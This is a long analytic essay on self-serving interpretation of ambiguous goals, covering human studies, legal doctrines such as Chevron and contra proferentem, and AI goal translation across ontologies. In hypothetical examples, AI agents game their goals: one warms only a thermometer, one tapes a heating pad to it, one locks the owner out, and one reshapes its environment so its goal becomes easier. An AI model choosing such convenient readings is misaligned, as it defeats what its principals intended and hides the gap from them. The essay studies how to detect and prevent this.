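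Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. Teachers' unions and school boards often argue about pay by pointing to comparable districts, which requires a judgment about which districts are comparable. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a survey of Pennsylvania negotiators that found self-serving bias in what they considered fair. Autor points out that the survey was not an experiment, and that negotiators might name convenient districts as a tactic without believing they are comparable.

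The best evidence on legal rules comes from a classroom study, *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), which analysed 391 answers from law students who had taken part in a mock Supreme Court argument of an insider-trading case. Under an earlier ruling, a person who trades on a tip is guilty only if the insider who gave the tip received a personal benefit, and the argument was largely about what counts as a benefit. In groups of three, students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as judge. Afterwards, they predicted anonymously which side would win. Over half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The share among judges was in between.

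In most of the classes, the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. In two semesters, Spamann also reminded half the students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder made no detectable difference.

The two sides' predictions can't both have been right, but the experiment can't show which side was biased, because nobody knows the true chance of a government victory. It also measured predictions about a court, not decisions that the students would act on. Still, a desire to win doesn't easily explain the results, since the argument was over and the students gained nothing by predicting a victory for their own side. Spamann therefore avoids the terms "self-serving bias" and "motivated reasoning", and thinks the results fit better with theories in which people's view of the evidence shifts until it forms a coherent story.

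If so, an agent can end up with a convenient reading without comparing readings by value, because its interests only have to determine which arguments it rehearses. Instructions to be fair don't prevent this. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants investigated a university cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. They favoured the side they worked for, although the experimenters had told them to be objective.

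### Moral wiggle room

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes experiments in which participants could see what fairness required but had a way to avoid facing it. They divided money between themselves and a stranger. Option A paid the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid both $5. Most people facing a choice like this took the fair option, as Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports.

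In another version, participants knew only that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5. The stranger got either $1 under A and $5 under B, as before, or the reverse. Participants could click a button to find out which, for free. According to Grossman and Hua's *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), 44% chose without clicking.

Suppose the two arrangements are equally likely. For someone who doesn't know which applies, taking A is hard to criticise, since the stranger gets $3 on average under either option. The fault lies in not clicking to find out. A participant who clicks and then makes sure the stranger gets $5 ends up with $5.50 on average. One who stays ignorant and takes A gets $6, while the stranger gets $3 on average. By staying ignorant, the participant gains 50 cents on average and costs the stranger $2.

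The participants avoid learning anything that would oblige them to do the harder thing, though they don't interpret anything in their own favour. Armstrong's agent did the same when it avoided asking whether its goal was cake or death.

Dana and colleagues also tried a version with two deciders, in which the stranger got the low payment only if both chose selfishly. Each decider was much more likely to choose selfishly than a person deciding alone. The researchers conclude that many people are fair in the simple version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

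The hidden-payment result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. Grossman and Hua add up 14 studies and find that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, with rates ranging from 16% to 73%. But some studies found no effect, including ones in Norway, ones with charitable donations and ones with trust games. Not all of the ignorance is deliberate, since some participants may not have paid attention, and fewer stay ignorant when the screen reveals the payments unless they opt out.

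*Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010) is the study that bears most directly on ambiguity. Participants chose between a fairly equal division and an unfair one that gave the other person less and made that payment depend on a lottery. The chance of winning was always 50%, but some participants knew this, while for others the odds were ambiguous. As an illustration, suppose the other person gets $10 if a red ball is drawn from a bag of 100 red and black balls. If the bag is known to hold 50 of each, the chance is worth $5. If the number of red balls is unknown, a person who would like to take the unfair option can assume that 70 are red and value the chance at $7.

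People usually dislike ambiguous odds, but these participants took the unfair option more often when the odds were ambiguous, and they overestimated what the other person would get. In an earlier version of the work, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, Haisley and Weber (2005) report that participants overestimated this even when they could earn money by being accurate. It is less certain whether ambiguity has an effect beyond that of ordinary risk. Muharam, in a bachelor's thesis on the question, finds no consensus among researchers.

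The extra unfairness disappeared when the experimenters held participants to the view of ambiguity they had expressed before they could use ambiguity as an excuse. The litigants also did better when they judged the file before learning their role. In both experiments, people were more even-handed when they had to form a view before they knew which one would suit them.

### Keeping the letter of a rule

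The participants in these studies mostly seem to have believed their own interpretations. Companies and public bodies can also follow a reading of a rule that they know its author would reject. In 1991, Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this creative compliance, meaning using the law to escape its control without breaking it. Their examples include companies that borrowed money without showing the debt in their accounts. British law required a group's accounts to include its subsidiaries' debts, and it defined a subsidiary by tests such as the ownership of more than half the shares. A company could therefore set up another company that it controlled in practice but that failed the tests, and borrow through it.

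Such a company takes the narrowest reading of "subsidiary" and builds something that falls just outside it. Parliament widened the definition in 1989, but a more exact rule also gives people more exact instructions for avoiding it. McBarnet and Whelan therefore considered using a broad principle instead, such as the requirement that accounts give "a true and fair view". They didn't think this was a simple cure, because people who have to follow a broad principle want to know in advance what it requires. They press for guidance, which then becomes a new set of detailed rules.

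Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found a similar pattern in their 2006 study of targets in the English health service. The government wanted hospitals to deal with patients in accident and emergency departments within four hours, but the target left open when the four hours began. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, and those ambulances couldn't answer other calls while they waited. A patient would count the four hours from reaching the hospital, but a hospital that counted from when the patient came through the door could meet the target without treating anybody sooner.

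Reported waiting times improved greatly under the targets, but Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Moving waiting out of the statistics also removes the evidence that would reveal the practice. Similarly, the owner of the warm room has only the thermometer, and cannot tell from its reading that the agent has taped a heating pad to it.

### Four legal defences against interested readers

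Legal systems use several rules against convenient readings, and each of them changes a different part of the situation.

The oldest remedy for self-serving readings is to take the decision away from the interested party, on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. A famous English example is Thomas Bonham's case of 1610. The College of Physicians had fined and imprisoned him for practising medicine without its licence, and kept half of such fines. The court held that the college could not be both judge and party. An independent judge has no stake in which reading is adopted, though a party that can choose where to sue may still pick a judge likely to favour its reading.

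Under a second rule, *contra proferentem*, courts read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it, which removes the drafter's reason for being vague. Suppose an insurance policy excludes "floods" and a burst water main does £10,000 of damage to a customer's kitchen. If courts would accept the insurer's reading half the time, the vague word saves the insurer £5,000 on average for each such claim. If courts always read it against the insurer, the word saves nothing. The insurer can still exclude burst mains in plain words, which lets the customer know before she signs. But the rule gives the customer a reason to look for ambiguities, so courts usually apply it only to terms that remain unclear after they have considered the rest of the contract.

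The duty of good faith limits what a party may do to make a convenient reading apply. Suppose someone agrees to buy a house on condition that she can get a mortgage, then changes her mind and never applies for one. Read literally, the contract lets her withdraw because the condition has failed. Courts generally hold that she can't rely on a failure she caused. The robot that parked in the obstacle's corner also relied on a failure it had caused, and Majumdar and colleagues' repair prevents this much as good faith does.

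Under the last of the four, substance over form, judges ask what a transaction really was, whatever its documents call it. The leading American case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. If her company had simply given her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The law didn't tax shares received in a corporate reorganisation, so she created a new company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and took the shares. Every step met the statute's definition. The Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but asked whether the statute was meant to cover what she had done. It decided that the new company had no business purpose and that the reorganisation disguised a transfer of the shares to her.

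This defence covers tricks that nobody foresaw, which a list of forbidden transactions can't. But it works only if the judge can identify the statute's purpose independently of its words, and it makes the law harder to predict for people trying to follow it honestly.

### *Chevron* and the agency as interpreter

For forty years, American law let federal agencies choose among readings of a statute even when they had an interest in the result. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. A company that built or changed a major source of pollution in certain areas needed a permit. If each chimney was a source, every new one might need a permit, but if the whole plant was a source, a company could add a chimney without a permit as long as it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Environmental Protection Agency rejected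 the whole-plant reading for these areas in 1980, then adopted it in 1981 after a change of president.

The Supreme Court upheld the new reading and set out a two-step procedure. A court first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another. In the terms used for agents, the first step was a test of fit, and the agency could select any reading that passed it.

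Supporters argued for trusting the agency with this choice because agencies know the subject and answer to an elected president, whereas federal judges hold office for life. An ambiguous statute often leaves a policy question open, and Congress may have preferred that an agency settle it. A single agency can also give one answer for the whole country, where a dozen courts of appeals might give several.

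The main objection to deferring to agencies' readings of statutes was that agencies have policies to carry out and would prefer the readings that let them do so. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Court held that courts should defer even to an agency's reading of the limits of its own authority. Critics saw this as letting a party judge its own case.

Agencies could also change how they read a statute. The Federal Communications Commission has regulated internet providers under a statute that distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which it may regulate strictly, from an "information service", which it may not. In 2015 it put broadband in the first category, and an appeals court upheld this in 2016. In 2017, under a new president but with the same statutory wording, it voted to move broadband to the second category. The same court upheld the central part of that decision in 2019.

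*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. The fishing law at issue let the government require boats to carry observers but didn't say who should pay for them in the herring fishery. The agency read it as allowing the government to make the boats' owners pay, which helped to fund more monitoring. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies operate, tells courts to use their own judgement on questions of law. In his view, even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and a merely permissible one is not enough.

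Justice Elena Kagan's dissent described questions that legal skill does not obviously answer, such as when a chain of amino acids becomes a "protein" in drug regulation. She thought Congress would want the agency's scientists to decide that.

The disagreement depends partly on whether such a statute has a best reading. If it does, an agency with a programme to defend is poorly placed to find it. If nothing in the text, history or purpose of the law settles the matter, whoever decides is making policy, and the agency may be the better choice because voters can eventually change its leadership. A single rule for all ambiguous statutes was therefore bound to suit one kind badly. Kagan's strongest examples are of the second kind, while the question of how the agency funds its observers looks more like the first.

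Judges who take over the decision from agencies have preferences too. Spamann cites studies in which law clerks' and law students' political views affected how they perceived legal arguments, though he doubts that this carries over to disputes in which they have no prior stake. But unlike an agency, a judge normally doesn't have to carry out the policy, so a reading that makes the policy easy to achieve doesn't improve her own record.

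In January 2025 a federal appeals court cited *Loper Bright* in striking down the FCC's 2024 decision to return broadband to the stricter category, and held that broadband is an information service. A later commission can no longer change this just by adopting another permissible reading. But agencies still have some discretion. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can delegate choices to them, for example by telling them to set "reasonable" limits, and earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* still stand. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much an environmental review should cover, because that depends more on facts and practical judgement than on the meaning of the law.

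### Loopholes and what they show about motive

People also exploit ambiguity in everyday requests. A father tells his daughter to put the tablet down, and she lays it on the table and keeps watching. Sophie Bridgers and colleagues have studied such loopholes in adults and children. Adults reported that loopholes are common and that people use them mostly with others of equal or higher standing. They also expected people to look for a loophole when their goals conflicted with the other person's and refusing outright would have bad consequences. Parents' reports suggest that children start using loopholes at about five or six. Children aged four to ten thought a loophole would get a child into less trouble than plain disobedience, and older children were better at inventing loopholes.

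This explains why someone would use a loophole. Suppose the girl values another half hour of television at 5, refusing would bring a punishment worth −8, and the loophole would bring a scolding worth −2. Obeying gives her 0, refusing −3 and the loophole 3. The loophole is worthwhile only because her father punishes it less than refusal. He presumably does so because he can't be quite sure she understood him.

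Unlike an interpretation shopper, the girl in this example knows what her father meant and pretends otherwise. The experiments mainly measured what people remember, expect or find acceptable, so they can't show how often a child who takes a loophole has sincerely misunderstood, or has half persuaded herself that the convenient reading is right. An observer would see the same behavior whether the child was pretending, mistaken or half persuaded.

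*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) has the same limitation, because the researchers put the goal in the models' instructions. A model that keeps its gold rings may only be following the more authoritative of two conflicting orders. Its behaviour doesn't show that it has a preference for rings, or that it would look for loopholes in instructions that conflicted with nothing else.

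An experimenter could learn more by asking the same person or model two questions about an ambiguous request: what did the speaker mean, and what will you do? Accuracy on the first question would be rewarded. Someone who correctly reports what the speaker meant but acts on the convenient reading is exploiting a loophole. If the reported meaning also changes with the payoffs, the person's understanding of the request is biased. Haisley and Weber found this kind of bias when people kept overestimating the lottery despite a reward for accuracy.

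## Choosing a reading without knowing what it would yield

An agent that has to restate its own goal may have no independent judge to ask. It can get some of the protection a judge would provide through value-blind selection, which means choosing a reading by a rule whose result doesn't depend on how well the agent could do under each one.

### A definition and a test

Let $R$ be the list of admissible readings, $E$ the agent's evidence about what its goal meant, and $c$ a description of what each action costs and what it brings about. A selection rule $\sigma$ turns these into a choice of reading or, if the rule involves chance, into a probability for each reading. The rule is value-blind if, for every $c$ and $c'$,

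$$\sigma(R, E, c) = \sigma(R, E, c')$$

Drawing lots is value-blind, and so is taking the reading with the shortest description.

The definition also lets us test for shopping by changing the penalties for the agent's actions and checking whether it selects a different reading. Suppose the agent in the warm room has four readings: warm air throughout the room (R1), warm air near the thermometer (R2), a high number on the thermometer (R3), and nobody cold in the room (R4). They yield 0.70, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99, so a shopper takes R4 and locks the owner out. If the penalty for locking the owner out were 0.05 instead of 0.01, R4 would yield 0.95 and the shopper would switch to R3. An agent that chose the reading with the shortest description would not switch.

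A test that changes only the costs of actions can fail to detect a shopper. Without R4 on the list, R3 is at least as easy to satisfy as R1 or R2 whatever the costs, because anything that warms all the air also warms the air near the thermometer, and anything that warms that air raises the number. A shopper can therefore keep R3 throughout the test, so the tester also has to change what the actions achieve. If the thermometer jams at a low number, nothing satisfies R3, and the shopper moves to R2, which still yields 0.90. An agent that had chosen R3 without knowing what it would yield would keep it and fail.

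The changes must also leave the evidence $E$ unchanged. If a barn is expensive to heat and its owner knew this when asking for warmth, that knowledge is part of $E$. The tester should therefore change the real price of heating without changing the owner's beliefs about it.

### Fitting the old model's structure

De Blanc's measure of mismatch depends only on the two models' tables and the two maps between them. The utility function is used only after the search for a map ends, so an agent that wanted to stand at the left end of the corridor would get the same map as one that wanted to stand at the right end.

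Reversing the goal is a useful second test. The shopper with the coin in a sealed box fails it. When it wants heads and its theory favours state $a$, it decides that $a$ is heads, but it would have decided that $a$ was tails if it had wanted tails.

De Blanc's plan is to translate the goal before anyone turns the agent on. This also means choosing a reading without knowing its payoff, since nobody yet knows what the agent will be able to do. He expects the agent to spread its belief over many ontologies, perhaps a family that the programmer describes concisely, and each would get its utility function in advance.

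This method of translation also keeps the units comparable. Each new state's utility is an average of old utilities, so it can't fall outside their range. But the family has to include the ontology that turns out to be right. If it doesn't, the agent is in the same position as AIXI-atomic.

Arbital describes an alternative in which the programmers fix the procedure in advance but not its results. They write a program that searches the agent's model for things matching a description. For carbon, the description might be units made of three kinds of smaller part, with each unit bound to four similar units in a tetrahedron. They run the same program again whenever the model changes. The programmers don't need a list of future ontologies, but they have to guess well enough how a future model would represent carbon.

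### Simple, smooth and symmetrical readings

Structural fit often leaves several possible readings. One way to choose among them is to give the agent preferences about its utility function, for instance that it should be smooth, symmetrical or simple.

Suppose an agent wants to get as far as it can along a five-kilometre road. Its old map divides the road into five stretches, numbered 0 to 4, and the number of the stretch is its utility. A new map divides each stretch into four, numbered 0 to 19 along the whole road. If each new position $s$ inherits the value of the old stretch that contains it, the translated goal is a staircase. The agent gains nothing by walking from position 12 to position 15, and then a full point for the next step. A smoother candidate is

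$$U'(s) = \frac{s}{4} - 0.375$$

Its average over each old stretch equals the old value. Positions 12 to 15, for example, average $13.5/4 - 0.375 = 3$. Both candidates match the old goal in everything the old map could represent, and an agent that prefers smoothness would choose the second without considering how tiring the road is. A probabilistic map like de Blanc's could also soften the steps by counting a position near a boundary as partly in each adjacent stretch.

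An agent with a preference for symmetry gives two states the same value if exchanging them would leave everything else in its model unchanged. It therefore values both states of the coin at 0.5, leaves the box alone, and expects 0.5, which is what its evidence supports. But once it has fixed these values it has nothing to learn, so it would refuse to give up 0.2 to find out which state is heads, even though the answer would bring it an average net gain of 0.175.

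Simplicity is harder to trust. "The number on this device is high" may well have a shorter description than "the air is warm throughout the room", which has to specify what air is, where the room ends and how much variation to allow. A rule that prefers short descriptions could therefore select R3 even if the agent never considered the heating pad. The shortest utility function gives every state the same value, so unless something else rules it out, the rule selects the same trivial goal that a shopper would seek out.

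### The theorem about simplicity

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves something close to this for an observer who tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. The paper models the person as having a reward function $R$, which describes what they want, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all their biases and mistakes. Their behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$. The observer knows the whole policy and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

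Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because for any $R$ there is some planner, possibly a very strange one, that turns it into $\pi$. The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity $K$ of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying $p$ to $R$. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
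2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce each of several absurd pairs.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits.

Take an owner who turns on the heating every evening. Three absurd pairs explain this perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves this way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
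| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the owner does, 0 otherwise | Wants only to turn the dial |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the owner does, 0 otherwise | Hates turning the dial and always does what they hate |

If $p_\pi$ is the planner in the first row and $(p, R)$ the simplest pair that fits, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

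where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The same holds for the other two rows. Any sensible pair also has an opposite of about the same complexity, made by reversing both parts. "The owner wants a warm room and heats it sensibly" has the opposite "the owner wants a cold room and is as bad as possible at getting one".

The word "reasonable" matters because program length depends on the language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single digit 0 and every competing pair takes pages to write. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge this and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

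They also argue, without proving it, that the pair most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to record exactly how a person is biased, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also reflects judgments about what counts as a bias, which differ between cultures and even within one person from day to day.

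Critics have replied that a person's behaviour already contains this detail, since a mind with those wants and biases produced it. The shortest program for the behaviour might therefore work through the person's wants, which would put the sensible pair among the simplest. They add that the same reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to find the laws of nature, because "these events just happen, in this order" also fits every observation. One can reply that a physicist who only needs predictions doesn't have to know how much of each prediction comes from the laws and how much from the starting conditions, whereas the observer has to separate wants from mistakes.

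The critics are probably right that the complexity of the sensible pair is still an open question, but their objection doesn't help rule out the opposite pair. Searching for the highest value and searching for the lowest take equally short programs, so even if the sensible pair is the simplest, simplicity hardly distinguishes a wish for warmth from a wish for cold.

The theorem applies most directly to an agent that has to infer what the owner meant from the owner's behavior. An agent with an old utility function is better off, because that function already ranks warm above cold, which excludes the zero reward and the reversed one. But the old function assigns no value to kinds of thing that appear only in the new ontology. The simplest extension may be to give them all the value 0. An agent that did so would resemble the one that cared only about diamonds of fundamental carbon.

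Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They think people must share such assumptions, since people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. Not knowing what each reading would yield doesn't supply the assumptions either. Somebody has to put them into the rule, preferably before knowing which reading the assumptions support.

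### A blind draw in the warm room

The simplest blind rule is to draw one of the readings at random. If R1, R2 and R3 are equally likely to be the one the owner intended, this rule is worth 0.53 on average, compared with 0.31 for shopping and 0.70 for the mixture rule.

The draw does better than shopping because it sometimes selects a demanding reading. As the agent discovers easier readings, the draw gets worse only to the extent that they make up more of the list. It does worse than the mixture rule because it commits the agent to one reading and ignores the other two. The result also varies widely, from 0.70 if the draw selects R1 to 0.31 if it selects R3, in which case the agent does exactly what a shopper would.

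A blind rule that uses evidence can have the same weakness. Suppose the evidence makes R3 the most probable reading at 0.4, with R1 and R2 at 0.3 each. An agent that adopts the most probable reading warms the thermometer, which is worth 0.38 on average, while heating the whole room is still worth 0.70. The agent chose its reading honestly, but it planned as though the other readings, with a combined probability of 0.6, had been ruled out.

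The mixture rule can also be blind if the agent sets its weights on the readings without looking at costs, then uses the costs to choose an action. Anyone running the cost test therefore has to check the weights, because an honest agent's actions should change when costs do.

An observer who can't see the weights could test an agent by seeing how much it would give up for the owner's answer. With equal weights, an agent that follows the mixture rule would give up as much as 0.16, while a shopper would give up nothing because it already expects 0.98. The test identifies agents that still treat the question as open, but it doesn't distinguish a shopper from an agent that drew R3 by lot and now considers the question settled. Arbital recommends asking the programmers over optimising for a mixture of all the matches, especially when different matches call for different strategies.

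### Shopping for the ontology instead

A blind rule assigns a reading to each ontology, but the agent may still have some choice about which ontology to adopt. If it chooses the one with the most convenient translation, it gets

$$\max_{O} V(\sigma(O))$$

and it has gone shopping one step earlier.

Suppose two new models predict the thermometer equally well. The first divides the air into cells that fill the whole room. The second has a single cell of air around the thermometer and treats everything beyond it as background. The agent applies the same blind rule to both, "every cell of air should be warm". The rule amounts to R1 in the first model, which yields 0.70, and to R2 in the second, which yields 0.90. An agent can therefore get the higher yield by adopting the second model and still truthfully report that it followed its rule.

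The agent should therefore also choose its ontology blindly, by how well each one predicts, and the test should cover the choices of reading and ontology together. If a change in the price of heating leads the agent to adopt a different model of the air, it has not chosen blindly, unless the price is evidence about the air. Blind choice is hard to enforce when models predict equally well, because the agent then has to choose on other grounds, such as ease of calculation, which often favors a smaller model.

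*Natural Latents* (2025) identifies cases in which the choice of ontology would matter less. It considers two agents whose learned models predict the same observations but contain different hidden variables, and gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable has to account for everything that separate parts of the observations have in common, and each part has to be enough to reveal it. The temperature of a well-stirred bath is an example, because it is all that the readings of several thermometers in the bath have in common, and any one of them shows it. The paper proves that these conditions guarantee such a function exists, that no more general conditions do so without further constraints, and that the result is robust to small violations of them.

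If an agent's goal concerns such a variable, every model that predicts equally well contains it in some form, so the agent gains less by switching between them. The coin in the sealed box fails the conditions completely, and a rival theory could predict the sensor's one symbol perfectly without any state for the coin's face. The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions, but an agent usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better.

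### Feeding the rule

A rule that chooses a reading without knowing its payoff can still be given evidence that someone selected with the payoffs in mind. For example, an agent might question the owner only in the warm corner and then apply such a rule to the answers. Conservation of expected ethics and uninfluenceable learning are attempts to prevent this.

An agent whose goal is translated by structural fit could even alter the structure. Suppose the agent in the five-place corridor puts up a partition after the fourth place and then models only the places it can reach. Its new model has four places, the same actions and the same sensor signals as the old one. De Blanc's conditions require models with the same structure to match exactly, so the old "right end" now corresponds to the partition, and the goal is one step closer. To prevent this, the translation has to use the corridor as it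 was before the agent began to act on its new model. Arbital includes a requirement of this sort among the things a theory of goal translation should prove. The agent must have no motive to change the universe so that its goal gets identified in a particular way.

When readings tie, the planner gets another chance to choose the one it prefers. If the rule is to take the first reading on the list, whoever writes the list makes the choice. Drawing lots avoids that, but the agent must draw only once, because redrawing until it likes the result is also interpretation shopping.

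### Preregistration

Scientists have the same problem when they test a hypothesis. A hypothesis stated in words can be tested with many different statistical analyses, and the researcher usually hopes that the result will be "significant", meaning that it would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. So about one in twenty tests of a non-existent effect should succeed by luck.

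Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how far flexibility can raise the false-positive rate. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed, and let the imaginary researcher make a few ordinary decisions after seeing the data.

| What the researcher leaves open | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
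| Whether to add 10 more participants to each group | 7.7% |
| Whether to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the four decisions combine freely, they allow $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 72$ analyses. Many of these overlap, as readings of a goal do, so the researcher's chance of a false positive is about the same as with 18 independent tests.

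They also demonstrated the problem with a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and according to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger. Every statement in this account was true, but it left out that 34 students took part, that some heard a third song, that the researchers checked the results after about every ten participants, and that the difference was significant only after they adjusted for the age of each student's father.

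Simmons and colleagues attribute most such results to self-serving interpretation of ambiguity, citing research on motivated reasoning and bargaining. In roughly 30 articles, they found that researchers who discarded "too fast" reaction times used cutoffs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is wrong, so each is easy to justify afterwards.

The first remedy in "False-Positive Psychology" is for researchers to decide when to stop collecting data before they begin, and to publish the rule. The rule can be arbitrary, such as collecting as many observations as possible before the end of the semester. This is a pure form of value-blind selection, since the choice of rule hardly matters as long as the results can't influence it. Without a fixed rule, a researcher who starts with ten people per group and checks the results after each addition, up to fifty, will find a false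 effect 22% of the time. Many researchers now go further and preregister their studies, filing their whole analysis plan before they see the data.

The other remedies rely on disclosure. Researchers have to list every measure and condition, and report the results with and without any exclusions. An agent could likewise list every reading it considered and the value it could attain under each. Disclosure can't reveal studies that a researcher never publishes or readings that an agent leaves off its list.

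Simmons and colleagues reject a switch to Bayesian statistics as a solution, because choosing the prior probabilities gives researchers one more thing to adjust. The same applies to an agent's preferences for smooth or simple utility functions. If the agent can set the weight on smoothness after seeing what each weight would yield, it can pick the one that makes its goal easiest to satisfy.

Safeguards are also open to convenient readings. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) look back at their earlier paper, which had asked for larger samples. They begin by quoting a 2012 article that cited the paper to defend a small sample, on the ground that an "unnecessarily large sample" might have produced a false positive.

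### Blind analysis

Preregistration works badly when the data are unlike what the researcher expected, just as a translation fixed in advance works badly for an ontology nobody foresaw. Physicists often use another method, blind analysis, which lets them look at the data while hiding the answer. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, defines it as a measurement made "without looking at the answer", and recommends it to guard against experimenter's bias, the unintended pushing of a result in a particular direction.

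UBC's *Blind Analyses* describes the physicist William Fairbank's search for particles with a third of an electron's charge. His group levitated superconducting niobium spheres in a magnetic field, measured their charges, and reported in 1981 that some came in thirds. Fellow physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that they repeat the work with an unknown random number added to each charge. If a sphere's true reading were 0.34 and the hidden number 0.27, the analyst would see 0.61 and have to decide whether the measurement was sound without knowing whether it supported the theory. The group finished analyzing new data before subtracting the random numbers, and the results no longer showed charges in thirds.

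The new data may have differed from the old in other ways, so this doesn't prove that selection produced the original result. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman claim only "at least circumstantial evidence" that such bias affected past measurements. They report that blind analysis had become widely used in their field within about a decade.

The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called in *Nature* for other sciences to adopt blind analysis (Stanford News, 2015), and later described how psychologists might do so (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2017). *Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society* (MacCoun, 2020) treats it as a kind of deliberate ignorance, which can also help with reviewing papers and screening job applicants. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, blind analyses are harder to design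 and take longer, and some scientists resent time spent on fake data.

*Flexible Yet Fair* explains that the method needs at least two parties, a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who designs the analysis. The manager reveals the result only after the analyst has settled on a final plan. In the warm room, another person or one part of the agent would know about the heaters and the pad. The other part would receive the list of readings and the evidence, assign the weights, and only then learn how hard each reading would be to satisfy.

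This separation is harder to achieve for goals than for particle charges. A random number hides a charge completely, but the wording of a reading such as "the thermometer shows a high temperature" suggests an easy way to satisfy it. Hiding the price of a heating pad achieves little if the selector knows what heating pads are. The separation would work better if the selector were a fixed formula, or a person who knew the owner well but knew nothing about what the agent could do. That person should still be told what the owner believed heating would cost, since this helps show what the owner meant.

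### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Some choices between readings are questions of value, as when Arbital's diamond-maker has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. A rule that prefers short descriptions would probably include it, because "six protons" is shorter than "six protons and six neutrons". A rule that compares structures might give no clear answer, because the carbon atoms in the old model lasted forever, while a carbon-14 atom eventually decays into nitrogen. Both rules ignore what the agent stands to gain, but they also ignore whether anyone who wanted diamonds would care about the difference.

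Settling doubtful cases by the length of a definition hardly matters for diamonds, since only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14. It matters a great deal when the question is whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. People who argue about that consider suffering, empathy, language and much else. A rule based on the length of a definition would be free of self-interest, but it would still decide the question for a bad reason.

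Arbital suggests separating such cases from the rest of the translation. One part of the problem is to attach the old goal at least to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and the other is to recognise doubtful cases and refer them to people. Blind rules suit the first part well. In the second, it is useful to keep whoever decides blind to what each reading would yield. For example, someone who has promised to look after every person in a district should consider whether chimpanzees count as people before she finds out how many live there and what they eat. If she decides that they do, she can still take the cost into account when choosing how much to do for them.
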